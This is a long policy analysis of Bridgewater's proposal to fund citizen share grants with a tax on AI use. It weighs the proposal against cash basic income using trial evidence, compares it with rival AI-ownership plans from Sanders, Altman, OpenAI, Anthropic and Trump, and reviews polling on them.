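Each resident's $1,750 of shares would bring in about $18 a year at a 1% dividend, or $70 if the holder sold 4% of the shares each year. At that rate of sale, it would take 25 years to collect $1,750 if the share price stayed the same.

Shares look better if the government buys them every year, which is possible only if Bridgewater's estimate is an annual figure. The table assumes that everyone receives $1,750 of shares a year, reinvests the dividends and sells nothing. Returns are after inflation. The last column shows how many yearly grants a person would need before 4% of their holding was worth $1,750, the amount a basic income would have paid them every year.

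| Annual return | Holding after 10 grants | After 20 | After 30 | Grants needed to match the cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $17,500 | $35,000 | $52,500 | 25 |
| 3% | $20,100 | $47,000 | $83,300 | 19 |
| 5% | $22,000 | $57,900 | $116,300 | 17 |
| 7% | $24,200 | $71,700 | $165,300 | 15 |

American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the long run. Even at that rate, a shareholder would wait 15 years for the income a cash recipient would get from the start. A newborn could wait that long, but a 55-year-old whose job disappears would need the income sooner.

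Thirty such purchases would cost $18 trillion, more than Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI are worth together today, so the government would have to buy shares in many other companies too. If it gave each citizen $1,750 of shares only once, they would grow to about $7,600 after 30 years at a 5% return, and selling 4% of that would bring in about $300 a year.

### Why shares that people can sell resemble cash

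Recipients can sell shares for cash on the first day or use cash to buy shares. If trading were free and effortless, the two grants would be worth the same to everyone, and Jensen's choice between them would hardly matter.

Many people keep what they are given. Someone who would never open a brokerage account might hold free shares for decades, so a share grant would probably leave more people owning shares than a basic income would. The poorest would be the most likely to sell, but banning sales would deny them the main advantage of cash.

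Jensen's argument about politicians is also too broad. A cash grant that has been paid out is as hard for politicians to take back as a share is. But a share can keep paying its owner in later years without another decision by Congress, while a basic income stops if Congress stops funding it. People who sell their shares lose this advantage.

### Cash and work

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed American evidence. The researchers worked with OpenResearch, a research non-profit, on a trial partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid 1,000 randomly chosen people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and had household incomes averaging about $29,900 in 2019, so the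 larger payment raised those incomes by about 40%. According to Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment research, 58% had jobs and 57% were parents.

The recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and the proportion in the labour market was 3.9 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut back by a similar amount, so each dollar they received reduced the household's other income by about 29 cents.

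Vivalt and colleagues asked in detail about working conditions and found no improvement, although supporters of basic income hope that cash will let people hold out for better jobs. The results rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, although the youngest may have studied more.

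These effects are moderate, and a $1,750 grant would have smaller ones. If earnings fell in the same proportion to the grant, an adult who received $1,750 in a year would earn about $280 less.

Results from other American trials vary widely. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 122 trials that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid a total of $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 chose recipients at random and published results on employment. The average effect in those 30 was a 0.8 percentage point rise in the proportion employed, but the results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver.

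Much of that spread is probably due to chance. The median trial had 151 recipients and 175 people in its control group. With groups that small and about half of the participants in work, chance can easily move the result by 11 percentage points in either direction. The results of the four largest trials are closer together.

| Trial | Recipients | Total paid to each | Length | Change in proportion employed |
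|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $12,000 | 12 months | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $2,700 | 9 months | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | $36,000 | 36 months | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | $12,000 | 24 months | −5 points |

These four average a fall of 3.2 points. The Chelsea payments were the smallest and shortest, which may explain why employment there did not change. The trials also differed in quality. The Los Angeles researchers relied on surveys and lost touch with 55% of their original sample, while Vivalt and colleagues got answers from 96% of theirs in the final survey.

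Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) is more positive, reporting that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the more than 40 programmes it reviewed. The review mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and recipients' own accounts, and counting programmes gives a trial with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,000. Many trials also started while the economy was recovering from the pandemic, when more people would have found full-time work anyway. The organisation campaigns for cash payments and helped to fund two of the early trials, but it is right that none of the large trials found recipients leaving work in large numbers.

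Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen had similar results. From June 2021 the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and the research institute DIW Berlin compared them with about 1,580 people who received nothing. Everyone in both groups was between 21 and 40, lived alone and had a middling income. The recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group. They were more likely to change jobs, saved more, and reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction. But with only 122 recipients, the researchers could easily have missed a fall in working time of an hour or two a week, the size of the fall in the OpenResearch trial.

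### When a whole state receives the money

Trials give money to a few people in a large economy. Alaska pays a dividend to nearly everyone, which gives some evidence of what happens when a whole population has more to spend. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had followed a similar path before the dividend began in 1982. They found that the dividend had no effect on the employment rate, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They attribute this to some people working less while other people's spending creates jobs in places such as shops and restaurants.

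Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found stronger responses in later survey data. Their highest estimates, as reported by Corinth and Mayhew, are that a 10% rise in income from the dividend would cut work by 1.5% among men and 1.8% among married women. Both studies could be right, because people may work a little less while creating work for their neighbours.

Bridgewater's plan would probably create fewer jobs this way than Alaska's dividend did. Alaskans pay no new tax to fund their dividend, while a token tax would first take the money from AI companies and their customers.

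Shares could discourage work too if holdings became large. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found that American lottery winners earned 52 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income, though people who play lotteries may differ from everyone else. Hardly anyone would retire because of a $1,750 grant, but someone with the $116,300 holding in the table could afford to work less. Bridgewater therefore cannot assume that ownership avoids the usual objection to basic income.

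### Whether cash leaves people with anything

The best support for Jensen's preference for ownership comes from how the OpenResearch recipients used their money. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that recipients spent 56 to 74 cents of each dollar on goods and services and used almost none to reduce their debts. Some of the rest made up for lower earnings. Even after three years and $36,000, the payments may not have lastingly improved the finances of young, low-income households.

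If households like these treated $1,750 of saleable shares like cash, they would soon spend roughly $1,000 to $1,300 of it. The German recipients, who were better off and had no children at home, saved a good deal more. People with comfortable incomes would therefore tend to save a grant of saleable shares, while people with lower incomes would tend to sell the shares and spend the money.

Spending the money can be a good outcome if people needed it. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents in the OpenResearch trial spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients had much less stress and more secure access to food, but the improvement did not last. Their reported well-being also rose in the first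 year, then fell back to the control group's level while the payments continued.

### Trials that gave people assets

Economists have tested ownership much less often, and mostly to learn how it affects politics. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) gave financial assets to randomly chosen members of a sample of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before Israel's 2015 election, and encouraged them to trade. The assets tracked the value of Israeli or Palestinian companies and funds. Each holding was worth only $50 to $100, according to Econlife (2018). Every week for up to seven weeks, participants decided whether to buy or sell part of their holding.

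The Monkey Cage (2018) reports that by the end, the investors were about five points less likely than the control group to vote for Likud, the more hawkish of the main parties. They were four to six points more likely to vote for parties that wanted to restart peace talks. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects. Peace talks tend to raise share prices, but nobody stood to gain much on a $50 holding, and the investors kept their new views after selling. Jha and Shayo conclude that following the market had made people reconsider the costs of conflict. Jha and Shayo (2019) found that the investors also understood finance better three to four months later.

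This is evidence that a small stake can get people to think about the economy, which is part of what Jensen wants. But participants received money for following the market. Citizens who received AI shares in an account they never opened would not have that incentive, so the effect might be much weaker.

The results of a second trial are less favorable to Bridgewater's proposal. Margalit and Shayo recruited 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never invested in shares, and gave them money to invest for six weeks. According to Marginal Revolution's *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020), investing in shares moved people to the right on questions such as merit and personal responsibility. UnHerd (2019) adds that the investors became less willing to tax investment gains and regulate the market, but their views on unemployment benefits did not change. The shift was larger among people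 on the left and did not depend much on whether their investments did well.

If AI shares had the same effect, they would help protect citizens' holdings from future taxes, as Jensen hopes. They would also weaken support for his own proposals on compute. Six weeks is a short time, though, and the trial did not track how participants voted in later elections.

In the OpenResearch trial, giving people $1,000 a month had almost no political effect. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found that the money did not make them more likely to vote or more engaged in politics, and barely changed their political preferences. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* lists a few exceptions, including slightly warmer feelings towards other racial groups and a better opinion of the state governor, although the governor had no role in the payments.

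So $36,000 in cash changed people's politics less than $100 of assets did, but this is not a fair test of shares against cash. The Israeli participants were following prices during an election about war and peace, while the Americans received a monthly deposit from a charity. Voters might respond more strongly to a basic income paid by a government, which could claim credit for it.

### Savings accounts for babies in Oklahoma

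Children's savings accounts come closest to testing lasting ownership. In SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK), researchers from Washington University in St Louis chose about 2,700 babies from the state's 2007 birth records and made a $1,000 deposit in a college savings account for each of a random half. The money went into investment funds, and families could withdraw it only for the child's education. By the end of 2019, each deposit had grown to about $1,900.

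Almost every child in the first group kept an account, because parents did not have to do anything to get one. By the age of four, these children scored better on a measure of social and emotional development, with the largest gains in poor families. Their mothers reported fewer symptoms of depression and kept higher hopes for the children's education. No one had yet spent any of the money, so the gains must have come from knowing it was there.

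A locked account can therefore do some good before it pays anything out, which is one argument for banning early sales. But the state held legal title to the SEED OK deposits, so the trial provides no evidence that personal title matters. The families also knew what the money was for, and a grant of AI shares with no stated purpose might not change what parents expect for a child.

SEED OK compared Oklahoma children with and without the deposit, so it is better evidence than Britain's Child Trust Funds, which Berggruen and Gardels describe as a clear success. They note that the funds were worth £9 billion in April 2023, although the government had put in only £2 billion. Investment growth and families' own deposits account for the difference, but without a control group nobody can tell how much those families would have saved anyway.

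### Questions that no trial has answered

All the cash trials in Corinth and Mayhew's review took place during or soon after the pandemic. The payments were temporary, and most went to people on low incomes. People might respond differently to money they expected for life, for example by training for a different career or changing how they think about work. A trial with 1,000 recipients also cannot detect how rents and wages might change if everyone received a large payment, or how the taxes that funded it would affect people's choices.

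No one has tested either policy on people for whom work has permanently disappeared. The OpenResearch recipients who took longer to find a job could still expect to find one. If AI removed most of the jobs they could do, the small fall in hours would matter little compared with whether they could live on the payments, and they could not live on $1,750 a year.

The largest gap in the evidence is how people respond to owning shares in companies whose products replace them. A call-centre worker with a stake in AI's profits might feel better about the technology, or might sell at once in disgust. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by offering 8,000 people in exposed jobs $1,750 each, for a total of $14 million in grants. A quarter would get cash, a quarter AI shares they could sell, a quarter AI shares they had to hold for five years, and a quarter shares in the whole stock market. Within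 two years, the researchers would know how many people had sold, who they were, and whether the owners thought differently about AI.

### Universal basic capital and funds that pay cash

Altman's support has shifted from cash payments towards ownership since the OpenResearch trial. He told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments would not be enough, according to BIEN (2026), a network of basic income supporters. He now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a portion of an AI system's capacity that they could use, sell or donate.

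Berggruen and Gardels make the fullest case for ownership, which they call universal basic capital. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes more concentrated when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. If shares return 5% a year and wages grow by 2%, then after 30 years one family's shares are worth 4.3 times as much, while another family's wages are 1.8 times as high. A basic income gives the second family something to live on but no assets that grow at 5%. Berggruen and Gardels therefore want the state to give people capital at the outset rather than tax the rich afterwards. They also think that cash handouts cause resentment between givers and takers, while shared ownership gives everyone a common interest.

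Their argument holds only for people who keep their capital. It is also a reason to buy early, since a person who receives shares after 20 years of growth has missed most of the benefit. The claim about resentment is plausible, but none of the trials tested it.

Their best example is Australia, where employers have had to pay into workers' retirement funds since 1992. The funds now hold nearly $4.2 trillion, more than the country's annual GDP, and Australians are among the world's richest people, with average wealth of about $550,000 per adult (much of it in their homes). But the contributions are a percentage of pay, so someone who loses a job to AI stops receiving them. Berggruen and Gardels recognise this and call for a fund that does not depend on employment, which a token tax could finance.

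They also report that advisers to the Trump accounts have discussed giving each child a $1,000 interest-free loan, repayable after 18 years, instead of a grant. If the account grew by 5% a year, it would hold about $2,400, leaving $1,400 after repayment. At a government borrowing rate of 4%, the loan would cost taxpayers about $500 in today's money, half as much as a grant. The child would get nothing if the investment failed to grow, and someone would have to cover the shortfall if it shrank.

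*Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes raising people's income from capital by encouraging them to save. The proposal is meant to supplement welfare policies, not replace them, and the researchers expect it to help most in countries with low savings and weak social protection. The self-employed could gain in particular, because in some countries they have little access to benefits. But encouragement does not help people who have nothing left to save at the end of the month, so the government would have to make the first deposit for them.

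A fund that keeps the shares and pays out cash would combine the two approaches. According to 杨, the fund in Senator Sanders's bill would pay Americans 5% of its value each year. If it held $7 trillion of shares, the LPE Project's estimate, each person would get about $1,020 a year. A fund built with Bridgewater's $600 billion would pay each person about $87 a year. With a 5% return after inflation, the fund could keep up these payments indefinitely, but with a 3% return it would lose about a third of its value in 20 years.

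In *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?*, Santens proposes funding monthly payments by requiring every corporation with revenue above $100 million to issue new shares worth 1.5% of the company each year. Santens expects this to raise more than $1.4 trillion a year, enough for about $365 a month per person. To raise that much, the companies would have to be worth at least $93 trillion in total, well above the value of the American stock market at the end of 2025. The government would also have to sell nearly all the shares to make the payments in cash, leaving the public with an income but hardly any lasting ownership.

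The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians has paid its members a share of casino profits since the 1990s. Randall Akee and colleagues found that the payments did not reduce parents' employment and that children from the poorest households completed about one more year of school. The casino belongs to the tribe as a whole, so members cannot sell their stake. The tribe keeps children's payments in trust until they grow up.

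Congress could build a similar rule into individual accounts. Each person would own AI shares that they could not sell freely, and the account would automatically pay out 4% of its value every year. Politicians could not veto the annual payment, and owners would receive some money from the start. But $1,750 of shares would pay only $70 a year, so anyone who lost a job would also need unemployment benefits or a separate cash payment.

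## Rival plans in Washington and public opinion

Several politicians and AI companies also want Americans to own part of the AI industry. The plans differ mainly in how the public would get its stake and who would hold it. Under Bridgewater's proposal, the government would tax AI use, buy shares at the market price and give them to individuals. Most of the rival plans would have companies hand over shares for free, and several would keep those shares in a public fund.

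### Senator Sanders's share tax

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the most detailed rival plan on 18 June 2026. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each large AI company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of the company. A company worth $1 trillion with 1 billion shares would issue another billion to the Treasury. Each share would fall from $1,000 to about $500, and the public would own about $500 billion of shares without the government spending anything.

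The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Both Nvidia and OpenAI would therefore owe it. The text does not exempt foreign companies, but the US government would struggle to make a Chinese or Taiwanese company issue it shares.

Companies with other lines of business, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the public would get half of only the AI operations. AT&T had about two years to break itself up in the 1980s, and its local telephone companies were easier to separate from the rest of its business than AI is from a modern search engine.

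The shares would go into a fund run by a seven-member commission. The president would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders submit, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allow. The directors could put workers' welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

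A company would have to match every class of share it had issued, so special voting shares would not protect its founders. On a literal reading, Anthropic would have to give the fund a copy of the single share through which its co-founders control most decisions.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund's annual 5% payout could start with more than $1,000 for everyone in America. But Congress would have to approve the money, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead. Alaska's dividend also depends on lawmakers' decisions. Bridgewater would avoid this weakness by giving people the shares themselves.

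It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, but if the companies paid dividends of 1%, the fund would receive only $70 billion. It would have to sell shares, borrow against them or press the companies to pay higher dividends. If it sold shares every year to cover the gap, its stake would fall from 50% to about 33% in a decade.

BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, lists Sanders as the only sponsor and shows no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

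### Why collect a tax in shares

Sanders took the idea from two American law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose 2025 paper *Sharing the Algorithm* proposed that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares. A tax on profits collects nothing from a company that loses money, and technology companies often lose money for years while becoming very valuable. A share tax would give the public part of that value at once, and the company would not need cash to pay it. It would also reach foreign investors and profits earned abroad, because a share is a claim on the whole company.

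Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the public has already contributed to these companies, because developers trained their models on people's writing, pictures and conversations, mostly without permission. Lawsuits and licensing deals would compensate only some creators, often with very little money, while a public stake would compensate everyone. It would also give displaced workers part of the profits from the technology that replaced them.

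They prefer shares to an excise tax like Bridgewater's because such a tax gives the public no say in how a company behaves. They also warn that a high excise tax could raise American companies' costs and help their foreign competitors. Bridgewater could avoid much of this problem by exempting exports and taxing foreign models that Americans use, but neither rule appears in the press accounts.

The bill goes further than the article. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not intend the public to have a controlling stake, and they wanted a tax rate that would discourage as little private investment as possible. A shareholder with 50% of the votes would control almost any company whose other shares were spread among thousands of investors. Bearer-Friend and Polcz have nevertheless supported the bill.

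### Objections to the share tax

Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports Cato Institute analyst Tad DeHaven's objection that a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. The government already buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) accepts the aim of sharing AI's wealth but warns that public ownership would tie the public interest to corporate profits.

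Sanders's bill partly addresses this by letting the fund's directors put safety before profit. But the fund's annual payments would depend on share prices, so a safety rule that halved those prices would eventually halve the payments too. The commissioners would also be less independent than they appear. The bill would let the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but in recent years the Supreme Court has struck down similar protection for the heads of some other agencies.

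The legal risk is larger. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect AI companies to argue that the share tax is a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires fair compensation. The tax has some legal support, since the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929, and the bill would dilute existing shares without confiscating them. But courts are more likely to find a taking when the government demands a specific asset than when it demands something interchangeable, such as money. No court has decided whether listed shares count as interchangeable, and it would be harder to argue that shares in an unlisted company such as OpenAI do.

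If the courts ruled that the rival plan was a taking, the government would have to pay roughly $7 trillion for the shares. Opponents could also argue that the plan is a tax on property, which the Constitution may require Congress to divide among the states by population. Bridgewater's plan runs little risk of either ruling, because shareholders would choose whether to sell and Congress has collected excise taxes in cash since the 1790s.

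Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect their tax to reduce investment in AI, because investors would own less of what they paid for. Sanders's version would reduce it further, because a company that issued more shares would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose the fund owned half of a $1 trillion company, and the company sold $10 billion of new shares. After it issued the matching shares, the private owners' original half would be worth $495 billion instead of $500 billion. They would lose $5 billion to the fund for every $10 billion the company raised.

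This would be a heavy cost for AI developers, which need outside money for data centres and pay many employees partly in shares. It would also affect companies too small to owe the tax. A start-up worth $5 billion would hand over a 50% stake when its AI sales passed $200 million, so investors would pay less for its shares from the start.

Analysts who spoke to The Center Square, a news service, predicted that companies would move abroad. The bill would still tax an AI company that moved its legal home but kept its management and much of its business in the United States. That rule would not affect founders who started their companies in London or Toronto. Windfall Trust also warns that a government that has taken shares once might do so again, and that some investors would leave before it could.

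Another objection is that many AI companies lose money. In June, Fortune (2026) noted that xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and compared a government stake in such companies to a bailout. The comparison does not fit Sanders's bill very well, because the companies would receive no money for their shares and the fund could not rescue a failing AI company. It fits Bridgewater's plan better, because the government would pay the full market price.

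### Taking shares or buying them

The government would need $500 billion to buy half of a $1 trillion company at the market price. It would have to tax about $1.4 trillion of AI sales at Bridgewater's 35% rate to raise that much. Sanders's plan would take the same stake in one step, at the shareholders' expense. Under Bridgewater's plan, AI companies and their customers would bear the cost, and shareholders who sold would receive full payment. Those shareholders might gain, since large purchases tend to push up share prices.

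A one-time 4.4% share tax on Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI would give the public the same stake as spending Bridgewater's $600 billion on their shares, without anyone having to meter AI use. Congress could give those shares to individuals, as Bridgewater wants, and a tax that small would discourage much less investment than Sanders's 50% tax.

A share tax is a serious alternative to the token tax for anyone who mainly wants citizens to own AI shares. Bridgewater could answer that buying shares is more likely to survive a court challenge and less likely to frighten investors. It also wants to tax AI's work more like people's and to cut taxes on wages, and a share tax would do neither. But investors in AI companies, possibly including Bridgewater and its executives, would lose money under a share tax and could make money from government purchases, so Bridgewater should explain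 why it prefers purchases to a share tax.

### Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a share tax in 2021, five years before Sanders did. His essay "Moore's Law for Everything" described an American Equity Fund. According to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026), companies above a certain size would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and each adult would receive cash and shares. Altman also wanted a 2.5% tax on privately owned land. He estimated that within about a decade the two taxes could pay each adult $13,500 a year.

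This is the rival plan most similar to Bridgewater's, because individuals would own the shares. It would also cover all large companies, so people would still benefit if the profits from AI went to the businesses that use it. However, the tax is annual, so someone who owned a whole company would have about 78% of it left after ten years.

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper moved from individual ownership to a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. Saunders's *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen* describes it as a national fund that the companies would help start. A fund that relies on donations lets each company decide how much to give.

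Altman met Sanders in June, soon after the senator announced his plan (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Writing for the LPE Project, Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that Altman agreed with some public ownership but not with a 50% stake. By August, OpenAI was considering giving the government 5% of the company, according to press reports cited in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $124 for each US resident.

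### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

In October 2025 Anthropic included taxes on tokens and a national fund with stakes in AI in a list of ideas for governments to consider. Its later plan is more specific about when to use them. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes three stages:

- With unemployment around 5%, the government would open investment accounts for children, young adults and workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. The accounts would include AI shares, and people could withdraw money while changing careers.
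- At about 10%, it would make unemployment insurance longer and easier to get, and pay for more retraining.
- If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, it would make payments similar to a basic income and raise more from taxes on consumption, capital gains and AI use.

Anthropic and Bridgewater agree that people should own AI shares before mass unemployment arrives, but disagree about the tax. Bridgewater would start the tax at 35%, while Anthropic would tax AI use only in an emergency worse than any recession since the 1930s. Saunders reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged other billionaires to support a well-designed tax now or face a bad one "designed by a mob" later.

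Allowing withdrawals during a career change would make a ban on early sales less harmful to people who lose their jobs. But Windfall Trust points out that Anthropic had not promised the public any of its own shares when it went public. The plan is still a company proposal, and Congress would have to fund the accounts.

### President Trump's interest in AI shares

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said he was exploring government stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Saunders quotes him calling this a "partnership with the American people" and suggesting that "pieces could be given to the American public". Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and by June 2026 the talks were about companies handing over shares voluntarily.

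Trump's advisers disagreed about who should hold shares in AI companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June. Bessent's version is close to Bridgewater's idea of individual ownership, but it would reach only children. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven notes that only Congress can create one.

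Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal to produce non-voting shares, and a later administration could cancel the deal. They also suspect that companies would offer shares in return for weaker regulation. Companies might find it hard to refuse a request for shares, because the government already has great power over them. In June it forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Fable model. A law that applied equally to every company would reduce both risks.

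The table compares these plans with Bridgewater's. It leaves out Representative Casar's token tax, which would pay for jobs and give the public no shares.

| Plan | How the public gets its stake | Who holds it | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater, August 2026 | Government buys shares with a 35% tax on AI use | Individual citizens | Informal talks in Washington; no known sponsor |
| Sanders, June 2026 | One-time tax of 50%, paid in new shares | Public fund | In Senate committee; no cosponsors |
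| Altman, 2021 | Yearly tax of 2.5% of company value, paid in shares | Individual adults | Altman now favours public funds |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Contributions from AI companies | Public fund | OpenAI reportedly considering a 5% stake for the government |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Investment accounts that include AI shares | Individuals | Company proposal |
| Trump, June 2026 | Companies hand over shares voluntarily | Undecided | Talks reported; terms not public |

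### What polls show

The research firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June 2026, just after Sanders introduced his bill, and published the results in July. Schena (2026) paraphrases the main question as whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. In Schena's version, such a fund invests surplus state revenue for long-term savings and economic stability. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69% supported the idea.

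That description fits Norway's oil fund better than Sanders's, which would get its shares by making companies issue them. The description also mentions the benefits of a fund but none of the costs to shareholders. The 69% is good evidence that the idea appeals to people, but weaker evidence that they would support the bill after a campaign against it.

When Verasight mentioned that Sanders backed the proposal, overall support fell five points to 64%, with 48% of Republicans in favour. If each version went to half of the sample, chance alone could explain most of that drop. Support was highest, at 81%, among people under 30, who tend to own the fewest shares and so would have the least to lose.

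Other questions produced different results.

| What people were asked about | Pollster | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund | Verasight | 69% |
| The same, with Sanders's name | Verasight | 64% |
| Giving everyone a direct financial benefit from AI companies' wealth | JUST Capital | 65% |
| Taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend, as one of seven ideas | Verasight | 40% |
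| Doing nothing, from the same list | Verasight | 9% |

The 40% comes from Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, in which people picked the ideas they would ask for. It may be lower than the 69% because many who didn't pick the dividend might have approved of it in a yes-or-no question. The dividend was the most popular choice, just ahead of free retraining at 37% and easier access to unemployment benefits at 36%.

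The poll by JUST Capital, a non-profit that studies what Americans want from companies, is less favourable to Bridgewater's proposal. Three-quarters of Democrats and 62% of Republicans wanted everyone to benefit directly, but nearly every group's first choice for how to do this was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. Only the youngest group leaned towards ownership. Most people seem to share Bridgewater's goal but not Jensen's preference for shares over cash.

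The word "government" may also reduce support. Voters were wary of government ownership of companies, according to a July CNBC report cited by Opinion Today (2026). The Trump administration was buying stakes in businesses at the time, so people may have been judging Trump as well as the idea of government ownership. Bridgewater could avoid some of this distrust by putting the shares in citizens' own names.

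None of these questions told people what the policy would cost them. Older polls on other policies suggest that knowing the cost greatly affects support. In 2017 Gallup found that 48% of Americans supported a basic income for workers who lost their jobs to AI. Fewer than half of those supporters would pay higher taxes for it, while about eight in ten wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay. In 2019 the health research group KFF found that 56% favoured a single government health plan, but only 37% did if it meant higher taxes for most people.

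A fair poll question about Bridgewater's plan would mention that a $20 AI subscription could rise to $27 and that each person might receive about $1,750 of shares. A fair question about Sanders's plan would mention that the share tax would cost someone with $100,000 in an index fund about $10,000 if AI companies made up a fifth of the fund's value. A pollster could put each plan to half of a sample, with and without these figures, and learn much more than from the current polls.

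### How Washington has received Bridgewater's plan

No member of Congress appears to have sponsored Bridgewater's plan by early December 2026, despite the firm's informal talks with both parties. HedgeCo.Net mentions critics but does not name them, and no legislator, economist or AI company appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected the plan by name. Some may support it privately, and many congressional offices would wait for a written bill before taking a position.

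Bridgewater's plan combines ideas that appeal to different parties. Casar's token tax has only Democratic sponsors, while Saunders argues that conservatives prefer to give people property or a cheque and the left wants a collective fund to pay for public services. A Republican might like Bridgewater's individual shares but reject the tax that pays for them, and a Democrat might support the tax but reject the individual shares. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, is an exception, since Windfall Trust reports that he wants the public to have a 50% stake in AI companies.

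AI companies would probably oppose a 35% tax. Amodei has suggested 3%, less than a tenth of that, and in its policy paper, OpenAI proposes a fund to which companies would contribute. Saunders notes that investors in the AI laboratories have funded political groups with budgets of around $100 million to elect opponents of regulation.

A sponsor would not need to pass the whole package at once. The Senate can approve taxes and spending by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, and the token tax, the share purchases and the tax cuts for workers could probably pass that way. The limit on compute and the interviews with laboratory staff would probably need the usual 60 votes, because they have little direct effect on the budget.
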